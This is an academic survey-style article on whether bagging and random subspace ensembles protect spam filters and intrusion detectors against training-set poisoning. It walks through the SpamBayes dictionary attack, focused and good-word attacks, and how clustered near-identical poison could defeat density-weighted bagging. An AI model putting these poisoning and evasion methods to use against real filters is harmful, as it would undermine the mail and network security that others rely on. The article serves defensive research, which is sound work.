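# Bagging and random subspace ensembles as defenses against training-set poisoning

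## Poisoned training sets and the two ways of building an ensemble

Bagging and the random subspace method each train many classifiers from one set of examples and merge their outputs into a single decision. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as wanted and unwanted email. Statisticians and pattern recognition researchers developed both methods in the 1990s to make classifiers more accurate. Around 2010, a few researchers began to argue for them as a security measure. They reasoned that if an attacker plants some bad examples in the training set, the combined decision of many differently trained classifiers might suffer less than that of a single one.

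Planting such examples is a form of poisoning, meaning any attack that inserts, alters or relabels training examples to make the trained classifier err. An ensemble, or multiple classifier system, is a set of classifiers whose outputs are combined. Each classifier is a member, and the learning algorithm that produces the members is the base learner.

### Why attackers can reach the training data

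Spammers change their wording to get past filters, so a filter trained only once becomes less effective. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied spammers who pad a spam message with words typical of legitimate mail. Without any feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer to each message got half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters they tested. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words. They recommended frequent retraining, which helped in their preliminary tests.

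A spam filter that retrains on new mail trains partly on mail that attackers sent. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an organisation that retrains its filter about once a week on everyone's incoming messages. If it trains on all mail, the training set includes the attacker's messages. Labelling the mail by hand does not keep them out, because they are spam and are correctly labelled "spam". Training only on the filter's mistakes is not safe either, since an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

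Intrusion detectors, which watch a network or a computer for signs of a break-in, have much the same problem. Many of them learn a model of normal behaviour from recorded traffic and raise an alarm when new traffic departs from it. As Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) point out in *Antidote*, attackers can shape the recorded traffic so that the model misses a later attack. Normal behaviour also drifts, so the detectors need frequent retraining, which *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, a set of slides on one family of these detectors, identifies as the attacker's opportunity. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attack industrial-plant detectors that keep learning from newly collected data.

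### Poisoning and evasion

Padding a spam message with good words is an evasion attack, which alters an input at test time and leaves the training data unchanged. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) makes the same distinction, calling attacks "causative" if they influence training and "exploratory" if they don't.

In their example of poisoning, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" A few days beforehand, the spammer sends a harmless message with the same words in a different order, such as advice to watch what you buy. A filter that checks only which words occur cannot tell the two apart. If it retrains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the pitch through, so the spammer does not need to disguise the pitch.

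A defence against evasion may not help against poisoning, and vice versa. A spammer attempting evasion looks for an input that a trained classifier gets wrong. A poisoner must act before training, usually without knowing exactly what else the training set will contain, but one successful attack can corrupt the classifier's decisions on many later inputs.

Barreno and colleagues also separate attacks by the error they cause. Some attacks let hostile inputs through, while others make the classifier block legitimate ones until its owner stops using it. The best-known poisoning attack on a spam filter makes it block legitimate email.

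### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

SpamBayes is an open-source filter that learns from counts of tokens, which are mostly words. It sorts mail into spam, "ham" (legitimate mail) and "unsure". For each word w it computes a raw score

p(w) = a / (a + b),

where a is the share of training spam that contains w and b is the share of training ham that contains it. A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in ham scores 0. The filter then pulls the score of any word it has rarely seen towards a default value, so that one or two sightings do not settle the matter. To judge a new message it takes up to 150 tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them, by a standard statistical method for pooling independent tests, into a message score between 0 and 1. With the default settings, a score up to 0.15 means ham, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything in between is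 unsure.

Nelson and colleagues attacked this filter with emails that each contain a dictionary, an enormous list of words that legitimate mail is likely to use. When the filter's owner trains on these emails as spam, the score of every listed word goes up. Ordinary mail that uses those words then looks like spam to the filter.

Nelson and colleagues assumed that attackers can write any message body but cannot choose the label, so every attack email enters the training set as spam. They regarded this as a handicap for the attacker, but it is hardly one when the attack is meant to block legitimate mail, because the attacker wants those emails labelled as spam and a careful human labeller would label them that way.

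So few messages can matter mainly because they sharply raise the scores of uncommon words, and ordinary mail contains many such words. In a training set of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in 50 of the ham and 10 of the spam has a raw score of 0.17. If 101 attack emails that all contain the word are added, it occurs in 111 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.69. The same attack raises the score of a common word, one that occurs in 1,000 ham and 250 spam messages, only from 0.20 to 0.26.

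One word's score does not affect another's, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. The best attack email would therefore contain every possible token. Nobody can send such an email, but Nelson and colleagues simulated it as an upper limit and also tested two practical versions. One used the 98,568 words in the Aspell spelling dictionary, and the other used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. The two lists share about 61,000 words. The Usenet list did more damage because it includes the slang and misspellings that people write.

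With 101 attack emails added to 10,000 messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of ham. Barreno and colleagues later gave a fuller breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% poison:

| Attack | Ham kept as ham | Ham marked unsure | Ham marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
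| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every token (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The training sets differ tenfold in size, so the 36% figure need not match the table exactly. Either way, the filter is useless to most people, because they would have to search the spam folder for legitimate mail.

The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack because it counts messages, and the attack emails are very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails held about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. An administrator who looked at message length would notice them. Nelson and colleagues also found that they could detect these emails by training small filters with and without each candidate email and rejecting any that reduced accuracy too much. This test caught every dictionary email in their trials and rejected no ordinary spam. It did much worse against a "focused"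 attack, in which the attacker sends only words expected in one particular future message, because that attack barely affects how the filter classifies other mail. In later, larger trials by Barreno and colleagues, the test also rejected about 3% of harmless messages and made training roughly a hundred times slower. Ensembles were therefore not the only candidate defence, but a defence that does not have to recognise each bad email would still be useful.

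Poisoning can do some unavoidable harm to any learner. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li showing that an attacker who fully controls a fraction β of the training examples can, in general, keep a learner from reliably getting its error rate below β/(1 − β). For β = 1%, that limit is about 1%. SpamBayes lost far more accuracy than this, which suggests that much of the damage came from how the filter learns and that a sturdier method could reduce it.

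### Two procedures

The training set has n examples, of which r are poisoned, and each example has d features, or measured properties. In a spam filter, a feature is typically the presence or absence of one word. In the attack above, n is 10,101 and r is 101. The ensemble has M members.

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, introduced bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". It varies the examples that each member receives:

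1. Draw k examples at random from the n training examples, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Train the base learner on those k examples, with all d features.
3. Repeat both steps until there are M members.
4. Give each new input to all M members and combine their outputs.

In Breiman's version, the sample size k equals the training set size n, and each sample is called a bootstrap replicate. Because sampling is with replacement, an example may appear several times in one replicate and not at all in another. Breiman mostly used 50 ensemble members for classification.

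Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, varied the features instead:

1. Choose F of the d features at random.
2. Set the other d − F features to a constant, such as zero, in every training example.
3. Train the base learner on all n examples in this reduced form.
4. Repeat until there are M members, each with its own choice of features.
5. For each new input, blank out the same features that each member did without in training, then combine the M outputs.

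Ho typically gave each member half of the features and built up to 100 members.

A bagged member may receive many, few or, with luck, none of the r emails an attacker plants, but it uses each one it receives in full. A random subspace member always trains on all r poisoned emails but uses only part of their content. When F is half of d, it ignores about half of the dictionary words in every email. Bagging can therefore produce a clean member, one whose sample contains no poisoned emails. The random subspace method cannot, so any protection it gives against poisoning must come from something other than clean members.

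### Averaging and voting

Breiman averages the members' outputs when they are numbers and takes a vote when they are classes. With two classes and an odd number of members M, which rules out ties, the class chosen by more than M/2 members wins. Ho averages the members' estimated probabilities for each class. Her members are decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no splits, and she grows them until each final branch holds training examples of only one class. Their probabilities are then nearly always 0 or 1, so averaging them amounts to voting.

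For other base learners, averaging and voting can disagree, which matters under attack. Suppose five members each give a message a spam score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off. Four of them give 0.4, and the fifth, badly poisoned, gives 1.0. The average is 0.52, so averaging classifies the message as spam, while voting classifies it as ham by four to one. Voting limits each member's influence to one vote, however wrong its score is. But it also ignores how confident the members are, so three members at 0.51 outvote two at 0, even though the average is only about 0.31. If the poison has pushed most members just over the cut-off, voting is the worse rule.

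### Ensembles before the security question

Accuracy was reason enough to use these methods. In Breiman's tests on decision trees, bagging cut the error rate by between 6% and 77%, depending on the data set. Ho's forests beat single trees on all four public data sets she tried. Bagging's gain depends on an unstable base learner, one whose output changes a good deal when the training set changes slightly. With stable learners, bagging does little and can slightly reduce accuracy. A filter that counts words over thousands of messages is probably closer to the stable end, so accuracy alone would be a weak argument for bagging SpamBayes.

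Developers of security software had their own reasons for combining detectors, such as being able to add a test when a new trick appears and drop it when the trick goes out of use. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) describes two widely used open-source examples. The spam filter SpamAssassin runs many separate tests on a message, adds up the scores of those that fire and compares the total with a threshold. The intrusion detector Snort raises an alarm if any one of its tests fires. These are ensembles only in the broad sense, because their members are different tests for different signs of trouble rather than copies of one base learner trained on random draws. Snort's rule would also be a poor defense against dictionary-style poisoning, because an attacker who wants legitimate traffic blocked would need to corrupt only one member.

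Researchers also reported good detection rates from combined classifiers. *Fusion of multiple classifiers for intrusion detection in computer networks* (Giacinto, Roli and Didaci, 2003) compared five ways of merging decisions. *Intrusion detection in computer networks by a modular ensemble of one-class classifiers* (Giacinto and Roli, 2008) used a separate module for each group of similar network services and reported high detection with few false alarms on a standard benchmark. Parikh and Chen (2008) tuned an ensemble to reduce the cost of its errors rather than their number. These papers concern how well ensembles detect attacks, not how well they withstand attacks on the ensemble itself.

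That second question became a specialty of a group at the University of Cagliari, chiefly Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera, Fabio Roli, Giorgio Giacinto and Igino Corona. Several researchers had already argued that an ensemble must be harder to beat than a single classifier because an attacker has to beat several classifiers at once. Biggio and colleagues judged the case for this to be "only intuitive and qualitative", apart from some experimental evidence. There was also evidence against it from work on identity checks that combine several body measurements, such as face and fingerprint, which had shown that faking just one could be enough to get through.

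The belief was also about evasion. It was based on the idea that an attacker has to fool each trained member in turn, whereas a poisoner plants one batch of examples in a training set that all the members share. The group's 2010 experiments, including those in *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010), still used inputs altered at test time. The five of them first tested bagging against poisoned training data in 2011.

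## The case for bagging: poisoned points as outliers whose influence is diluted

The argument for bagging starts from the idea that poisoned examples are outliers, meaning training examples that lie far from most of the others. Earlier studies had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, where an example's influence is how much the trained model changes when that example is changed or removed. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, reasoned that bagging should therefore reduce the influence of poisoned examples. They tested it on a widely used spam filter and a web intrusion detector, and called the results preliminary but promising.

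It is reasonable to expect poison to stand out, because an attacker usually controls only a small part of the training set and each planted example has to have a large effect. Honest messages mostly resemble one another, so losing one hardly matters. An email containing 90,000 words resembles nothing else in the inbox, and 101 such emails were enough to make SpamBayes useless. The argument also assumes that the outliers are few, which the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions. Some poison looks like ordinary mail, however, such as the harmless message about watches that a spammer sends to prepare the way for a later pitch.

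### What bagging does to influential examples

Much of the support for the claim about outliers comes from Grandvalet's *Bagging Equalizes Influence* (2004), which develops an argument he first made in *Bagging down-weights leverage points* (2000). To explain why bagging improves accuracy, Grandvalet examined how much weight each training example carries in the result. He did not consider attackers. The usual explanation was that averaging reduces variance, the amount a result varies from one random training set to the next. That reduction would be obvious if each member had a fresh training set, but bagging only resamples a single set.

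He began with a very simple problem, estimating the centre of a distribution from 20 numbers. Most of the numbers came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The rest came from a contaminating curve with the same centre and ten times the spread. He compared the average, the median and a bagged median built from 100 bootstrap replicates, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times at each level of contamination. The variances were as follows, and lower is better:

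| Contamination | Average | Median | Bagged median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| 5% | 0.321 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| 20% | 1.062 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 70% | 3.565 | 1.121 | 1.544 |
| 100% | 5.020 | 6.933 | 6.143 |

The table has no column for a bagged average because bagging leaves the average unchanged. Every number already has a weight of 1/20, and every number appears equally often over all the replicates.

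The median of 20 numbers gives a weight of one half to each of the two middle values and no weight to the rest. A bootstrap replicate omits some numbers and repeats others, so its middle positions often fall on neighbouring values. The bagged median therefore spreads its weight over several values near the middle. This helps at 5% contamination, when those neighbours are nearly all good data, but at 70% it brings in bad values, because only those at the very centre are likely to be good.

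These figures are not very encouraging for a defender. Contamination of 5% makes the average's variance about six times as large, and bagging does not reduce it. Switching from the average to the median removes most of the damage, and bagging the median then improves the result by about 12%. An attack would also be more harmful than this contamination, because the bad numbers here fell on both sides of the true centre, and an attacker would put them all on one side.

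Grandvalet then turned to regression, where a model predicts a number from several inputs. In least squares regression, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the recorded values in the training set:

fitted value at example i = Sᵢ₁y₁ + Sᵢ₂y₂ + … + Sᵢₙyₙ

The leverage of example i is Sᵢᵢ, the weight of its recorded value in its own fitted value. If the leverage is 0.9, raising the recorded value by 1 raises the model's prediction at that point by 0.9. Examples with unusual inputs tend to have high leverage because few nearby examples constrain the fit.

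His training sets had 60 examples and 30 inputs, so the average leverage was 30/60, or 0.5. Bagging kept that average but halved the standard deviation. It equalized influence, in his sense of the term, by lowering the leverage of high-leverage examples and raising that of low-leverage ones.

Equal influence did not improve the predictions. Breiman had already found that bagging this kind of regression increases its error, and Grandvalet explained why. When the only errors in the data are random noise of equal size, ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased linear method (the Gauss–Markov theorem), so no other unbiased way of weighting the examples can do better. Bagging did help a less stable method, which searches for the single most useful input and discards the other 29. About 10% of the examples, with an average leverage of about 0.6, largely decided which input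 the search picked. Bagging lowered that method's variance from 0.7 to 0.2 and barely changed its systematic error.

In the test closest to poisoning, Grandvalet gave all 60 examples error-free values, then corrupted the value of one example at a time. With ordinary least squares, bagging helped a great deal when the corrupted example had high leverage but did substantial harm when it had low leverage, and the average effect over all the examples was slightly negative. With the method that picks one input, bagging helped a great deal in the high-leverage cases, did slight harm in the low-leverage ones and helped on average.

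Bagging works best against high-leverage poisoned points, which an attacker unaware of the defence would want to use. An attacker who expects bagging has less reason to use them. Bagging also reduces the influence of some high-leverage examples that are correct and useful, such as the one or two messages from which a mail filter may have to learn what mail from a new bank looks like.

### Why resampling has this effect

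It may seem odd that bagging changes anyone's influence when every example appears equally often across the replicates. Grandvalet's answer is that what matters is whether an example is absent. The chance that a bootstrap replicate of n draws misses a given example is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.37,

so about 63% of members train on it and 37% do not. He fitted a smooth curve to data with one isolated outlier, whose leverage was 0.97. In replicates that contained the outlier, its leverage stayed near 0.97 however many copies there were. In the others it was zero. The average comes to about 0.63 × 0.97, or 0.61. An ordinary example also goes missing from 37% of replicates, but its neighbours keep the curve in roughly the same place, so its absence changes little.

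To check this, he altered the replicates. Putting every missing example back with a small weight moved the result close to that of the original, unbagged method. When he instead left the missing examples out and reduced repeated examples to a single copy, the result was almost the same as ordinary bagging. Drawing 63% of the examples without replacement should therefore work about as well as the bootstrap, and it did in his regression tests.

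Bagging dilutes the influence of outliers less when they are clustered. Suppose two outliers are so close together that either one is enough to pull the curve. A replicate misses both only 14% of the time, so their joint influence falls to 86% of its original value, compared with 63% for a single outlier. For a cluster of c such points, the remaining fraction is about 1 − e⁻ᶜ, which is 95% for three points and over 99% for five. Attackers who send many near-identical emails create this kind of cluster.

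Grandvalet acknowledged that bagging reduces the influence of a strong outlier but does not remove it, and that it does little about clusters of outliers. Bagging also gives more influence to examples that the original method would have ignored, so the bagged method may break down at a lower level of contamination than the original. For linear models, he recommended standard robust statistics instead. He thought bagging was more attractive for complicated models, where finding the influential examples directly takes a lot of computation.

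### Drawing suspicious examples less often

Weighted bagging tries to dilute the influence of outliers further by giving likely outliers a smaller chance of entering each sample. The idea has roots in statistics. Hall and Turlach studied bagging with outliers in a 1998 conference paper, which Biggio and colleagues cite alongside Grandvalet. Hall and Presnell's *Biased bootstrap methods for reducing the effects of contamination* proposes making contaminated data less likely to be resampled. Their method changes the resampling probabilities by a chosen amount, in whatever way most reduces the spread of the reweighted data.

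Shieh and Kamm (2009), in *Ensembles of One Class Support Vector Machines*, built a version of bagging for classifiers that learn from only one class. These classifiers draw a boundary around examples of, say, normal network traffic, and reject whatever falls outside it. A few outliers can stretch the boundary over large empty regions. Shieh and Kamm thought ordinary bagging would help only a little, since many of the bootstrap replicates would still contain outliers.

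They found the outliers with a kernel density estimate, which measures how crowded each region of the data is. The method places a small bell-shaped bump on every training example and adds the bumps up. If K(x, xⱼ) is the height at x of the bump centred on example xⱼ, the estimated density is

f(x) = [K(x, x₁) + K(x, x₂) + … + K(x, xₙ)] / n.

The density is high where many examples lie close together and low around an isolated one. Shieh and Kamm compared the density at each example with the density there after removing the example's own contribution. The removal makes a large difference for an isolated example, which supplies most of the density at its own location. They added the logarithm of the ratio to the example's outlier score, did this five times, and made the chance of drawing the example inversely proportional to its final score. They chose this over the simplest scheme, drawing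 each example with probability proportional to its density, because density estimates become unreliable when the data have many features.

Their ensembles had only ten voting classifiers. On three public data sets, they measured the share of the target class that each classifier or ensemble accepted while accepting no outsiders. For breast cancer records, the share rose from 67% for a single classifier to 89% for the ensemble. For handwritten digits it rose from 45% to 50%, and for radar signals from 9% to 18%. When they contaminated the training sets by swapping a quarter of the examples with ones from the test set, the breast cancer figures were 56% and 84%. The ensemble's advantage usually shrank when they allowed more outsiders through, and in one case the ensemble did slightly worse than the single classifier.

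Shieh and Kamm also tried deleting the most suspicious examples and training one classifier on the rest. On simulated data shaped like the outline of a square, this removed genuine examples from a sparse stretch of one side and left a gap there. Drawing suspicious examples less often does less damage, because a genuine example left out of one member's training sample will probably appear in another's.

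*Weighted Bagging for Graph Based One-Class Classifiers* (Seguí, Igual and Vitrià, 2010) applied two bagging strategies to a classifier that links all the examples of a class into a tree and accepts new inputs close to that tree. Outliers harm this classifier badly because the links that reach them run through empty space. Both strategies improved results on real data and on data that the researchers had contaminated. Seguí, Igual and Vitrià (2013) developed a nonparametric weighting scheme, which does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution.

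Shieh and Kamm compared weighted bagging only with a single classifier, so their results do not separate the benefit of the weights from the benefit of bagging. They also used random contamination. Random noise tends to scatter over sparse regions, where a density estimate gives it a low weight, but an attacker can choose where to put the poison.

### An ensemble built from pairs

Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011) took the idea of equal influence to an extreme in *Microbagging Estimators*. They started from the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. The examples nearest the boundary determine where it goes, so the method is sensitive to a few bad examples in the wrong place.

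Microbagging trains one tiny classifier on each pair of examples, one from each class. For two points, the boundary with the widest gap lies halfway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. The method combines the boundaries from all such pairs, so it needs no random draws. The combined classifier can be computed directly from the distances between the examples, without training each tiny classifier separately.

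Microbagging might help against poisoning because no single example can dominate by happening to lie near the boundary. If there are 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and 100 of the spam messages are poisoned, only 2% of the 25 million pairs of ham and spam include a poisoned message. But each pair gives a very crude boundary, and the average of many crude boundaries may not suit a complicated problem. Nelson, Biggio and Laskov compared microbagging with ordinary and robust support vector machines on several data sets. They presented it as an answer to noisy training data, which is an easier problem than poisoning.

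### What the stability theorems bound

Grandvalet's evidence came from experiments on particular methods, but learning theorists have proved more general results about how stable a learner is when its training set changes. Poisoning is one such change, so a strong enough stability theorem would guarantee protection against it.

Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, studied what happens when one example disappears. Let γₖ be a bound on how much the base learner's predictions change, on average, when it trains on k distinct examples and loses one of them. For numerical predictions they showed that the corresponding bound for bagging is approximately

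0.632 × γ₀.₆₃₂ₙ.

The factor 0.632 appears because removing an example affects only the members that trained on it. But each member also has only about 0.632n distinct examples, and most learners are less stable with less data. For many simple learners γₖ is proportional to 1/k, so the two effects cancel exactly and bagging does not improve stability. Elisseeff and colleagues give nearest-neighbor classifiers as an example, in agreement with Breiman's experiments. A filter that counts words probably behaves similarly, since one message among n shifts a word's frequency by roughly 1/n.

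If each member instead gets k examples drawn without replacement, the bound becomes (k/n) × γₖ. These bounds are upper limits, so a smaller bound does not prove that the actual change is smaller. Elisseeff and colleagues say that their results do not show that bagging improves performance.

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, removed the dependence on the base learner. Their result covers any learner whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, however unstable it is, and any training set, including one that already contains poison. Let p be the chance that a given example enters a member's sample. For a fixed test input, let δ be the fraction of training examples whose removal would change the averaged output by more than ε. With a very large number of members, the theorem guarantees any pair of values that satisfies

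δε² ≥ p / [4(n − 1)(1 − p)].

For full-size bootstrap replicates, p is about 0.632. With 10,000 training examples and ε = 0.1, δ is 0.0043. At most about 43 examples can therefore each change a given prediction by more than 0.1 when removed, which is a strong result for a theorem that assumes nothing about the learner.

The theorem is much weaker as a defence because it only limits how many examples can have a large effect, and an attacker who plants 43 examples could make those the exceptions. Soloff and colleagues proved that the single most influential example can move the output by as much as p, the share of members that receive it, which is 0.63 with ordinary bagging. Their proof uses a learner that memorises its training set and outputs 1 for any input it has seen and 0 for any other. Adding one example then changes the output of every member that receives it. Averaging limits the change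 to 0.63, but with voting the same example would decide the result, since 63% of the members is a majority.

Effects too small to count as exceptions can also add up. A hundred examples that each move a spam score by 0.01 could together move it from 0 to 1 if they all push in the same direction. Accidental errors tend to push in different directions and partly cancel, but an attacker can choose poisoned examples that reinforce each other. In the worst case, the limit for a group rises as it did for Grandvalet's clusters, to about 0.86 for two examples and 0.99 for five.

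The guarantee also depends on the number of ensemble members, M. Soloff and colleagues add an allowance of √((2/M) ln(4/δ′)) for random variation among the draws, where δ′ is a further fraction of exceptions. With 50 members and δ′ = 0.01, the allowance is about 0.49, which leaves little of the guarantee. Their simulations used 10,000 members.

Some stability results cover changes to many examples. Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, define stability by the average change in a prediction when m examples are added to the training set. But those examples are drawn at random from the same source as the rest, so the definition describes adding more honest data. A guarantee against poison has to hold for the worst group of examples an attacker could choose. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging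 against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves such a guarantee, showing that a bagged prediction stays the same as long as the number of poisoned examples is below a limit.

### Bagging does not reduce the share of poison

With uniform resampling, each ensemble member trains on the same proportion of poison, on average, as a single classifier would, although "dilution" suggests a smaller one. If 100 of 10,000 training emails are poisoned, every draw has a 1% chance of picking a poisoned one. A full-size replicate therefore contains 100 poisoned emails on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. Smaller samples contain fewer poisoned emails, but the expected share is still 1%.

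Any protection must therefore come from how the base learner responds to the poison. Bagging may help a learner that a single strange example can throw off, at least when such examples are few and the ensemble averages its members' outputs. It helps much less if the learner responds to the overall proportion of poison. Suppose a learner fails whenever its training set contains more than 80 bad emails. A single classifier trained on all 100 bad emails fails, and so do about 98% of the ensemble's members.

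The dictionary attack on SpamBayes shows that resampling changes little when the learner works by counting. In the earlier example, 101 attack emails raised the raw spam score of an uncommon word from 0.17 to 0.69. In a bootstrap replicate, the word appears in about 111 ± 11 spam messages and 50 ± 7 ham messages. By a standard approximation, each ensemble member's score for the word is then roughly 0.69 ± 0.04, so practically no member comes near the clean score of 0.17. This calculation covers only the raw word scores. Small differences between members could still matter for messages near a cut-off when SpamBayes combines those scores, so any benefit from bagging this filter has to arise at that stage.

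Weighted bagging is different, because it does change the share. Let e be the poisoned fraction of the training set, and let w be the chance of drawing a given poisoned example relative to that of drawing a given honest one. Honest examples then carry a total weight of 1 − e and poisoned ones a total weight of ew, so the expected share of poison in each sample is

share = ew / (1 − e + ew).

When w = 1, this share equals e. If 10% of the training set is poisoned and the weighting makes each poisoned example one-fifth as likely to enter a sample, the share drops from 10% to 2.2%, which is the large benefit that advocates of weighted bagging hope for. If the weighting instead makes each poisoned example five times as likely to enter, the share rises to 36%. These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment.

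The bad case is quite possible, because sampling by density favors crowded regions. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training emails are identical attack emails. The density estimate stacks 1,000 bumps in one place. If the density at a typical honest email equals the height of only 200 bumps, then drawing emails in proportion to density gives w = 5. Comparing the density with and without each email, as Shieh and Kamm do, does not avoid the problem. Removing one of the 1,000 identical emails lowers the density there by 0.1%, while removing the honest email lowers the density at its location by 0.5%. After five rounds, their formula gives a w of about 4.9.

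Dictionary emails come close to this case, since every one of them can carry the same word list. An attacker who expects either form of bagging can respond effectively by sending many similar emails. The cluster keeps nearly all its influence under uniform bagging, and under density weighting it may be sampled more often than legitimate mail. Deleting exact duplicates before estimating the density would stop the simplest version of this attack, but a spammer can vary a few words in each copy. Giving every dense cluster a lower weight would also be risky, because newsletters, receipts and automatic notifications arrive in large numbers and look much alike.

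## The case for random feature subsets: spreading a classifier's reliance over many features

The security argument for random feature subsets began as an argument about evasion, and it does not depend on poisoned examples being outliers. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) looked at spam filters that score a message by adding up the weights of its words. If such a filter relies heavily on a few words, a spammer who guesses them can get through by changing only those. Kolcz and Teo suggested spreading the weight over more words, including by averaging many classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the words.

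### Why uneven weights are easy to beat

A linear classifier computes a score

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is that word's weight, and w₀ is a constant. The filter blocks the message if the score is above zero. A spammer can lower the score by misspelling a word with a positive weight or adding a word with a negative weight.

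Suppose a spam message contains five words that the filter knows, and the bias w₀ is −5. If the weights are 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the score is 5, and misspelling the first word alone brings it down to −1. If all five weights are 2, the score is again 5, but the spammer has to misspell three words to bring it below zero.

Training tends to produce the first kind of filter. It gives the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training set, and a spammer can often guess which words those are. However, flattening the weights may cause the filter to make more mistakes on mail nobody has tampered with, because weak words then count for more than the training data justify.

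To measure evenness, Kolcz and Teo used F(k), the share of the total weight (ignoring signs) that the k heaviest words hold. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, condensed this into a single score:

E = [2 / (d − 1)] × [d − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(d))].

E is 1 when all the weights are the same size and 0 when one word has all the weight. In the example above, the uneven filter has shares of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which gives E = 0.5, while the even filter has E = 1. The calculation leaves out the constant w₀ because it isn't the weight of any word.

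### Training members without the best words

Biggio and colleagues noticed that Kolcz and Teo's averaging method is nearly the same as Ho's random subspace method. Kolcz and Teo's method averages the members' weights, and an average of linear classifiers is also linear, so the finished filter takes no more computation to run than a single classifier. Researchers already knew that Ho's method could improve accuracy, which made it a promising way to get more even weights without losing much accuracy on ordinary mail.

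Averaging evens out the weights because members trained without the strongest words give more weight to the others. Suppose a filter with two words gives them weights of 4 and 1 when it trains on both, but gives the first 4.5 and the second 3 when it trains on each alone. If half of the members train on only the first word and half on only the second, the average weights are 2.25 and 1.5, and E rises from 0.4 to 0.8. E rises in this example only because the second word can partly substitute for the first. If each word's weight were the same with or without the other, averaging would halve both weights and leave E at 0.4.

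Biggio and colleagues suspected that bagging might have a similar side effect. Each bootstrap replicate leaves out some emails, which could lower the average weight of the words that look best on the full training set and raise that of the others. They found existing theories of bagging hard to apply to this question, so they ran experiments.

### The 2010 experiments on word filters

Biggio and colleagues used the TREC 2007 collection, which has 75,419 real emails from April to July 2007, about two-thirds of them spam. They trained on the first 20,000 emails in order of arrival and tested on the next 20,000. The features were the presence or absence of 20,000 words, chosen for how much they revealed about whether an email was spam. The base learners were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard ways of fitting the weights.

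Each ensemble had 5, 10 or 20 members. Random subspace members used 30%, 50% or 80% of the words, and bagged members used random samples of 30%, 50% or 100% of the training set's size. Biggio and colleagues averaged the results over five runs with new random draws. They measured accuracy by the area under the part of the ROC curve where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate mail. The maximum is 0.1, so a score of 0.0994 means the filter caught 99.4% of spam on average over that range.

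With no attack, the results were as follows. The ranges cover all the ensemble sizes and sample sizes.

| Filter | Score without attack | Evenness E |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression alone | 0.0994 | 0.309 |
| Logistic regression, random subspaces | 0.0996 | 0.258–0.342 |
| Logistic regression, bagging | 0.0996–0.0997 | 0.330–0.346 |
| Support vector machine alone | 0.0993 | 0.233 |
| Support vector machine, random subspaces | 0.0992–0.0994 | 0.192–0.251 |
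| Support vector machine, bagging | 0.0995–0.0997 | 0.252–0.274 |

Neither method reduced accuracy noticeably, and the single filters were already so accurate on this collection that neither could have improved it much. Bagging made the weights more even in every setting, although Kolcz and Teo's argument was about feature subsets.

Random subspaces made the weights less even in some of the smaller ensembles, probably because some words went unused. E was lowest with five members, each trained on 30% of the words. The chance that all five leave out a given word is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and that word then has a weight of zero. With 20 members the chance is below 0.1%, and E rose to 0.335 for logistic regression and 0.251 for the support vector machine.

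Biggio and colleagues then attacked the filters. In the worst case, the spammer knew every weight. For each spam message in the test set, their program went down the list of words from heaviest to lightest. It removed words that counted towards spam and added missing words that counted towards legitimate mail, until it reached a set number of changes. They also simulated two less informed spammers. One worked from a list in which many randomly chosen pairs of words were swapped, and the other from a list in completely random order.

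Bagging always improved robustness to the worst-case attack, for both base learners. Random subspaces helped logistic regression slightly, except with five members, and never helped the support vector machine. That last result does not fit the theory well, because some of the support vector ensembles had slightly more even weights than the single classifier. Otherwise, evenness and robustness increased together fairly consistently.

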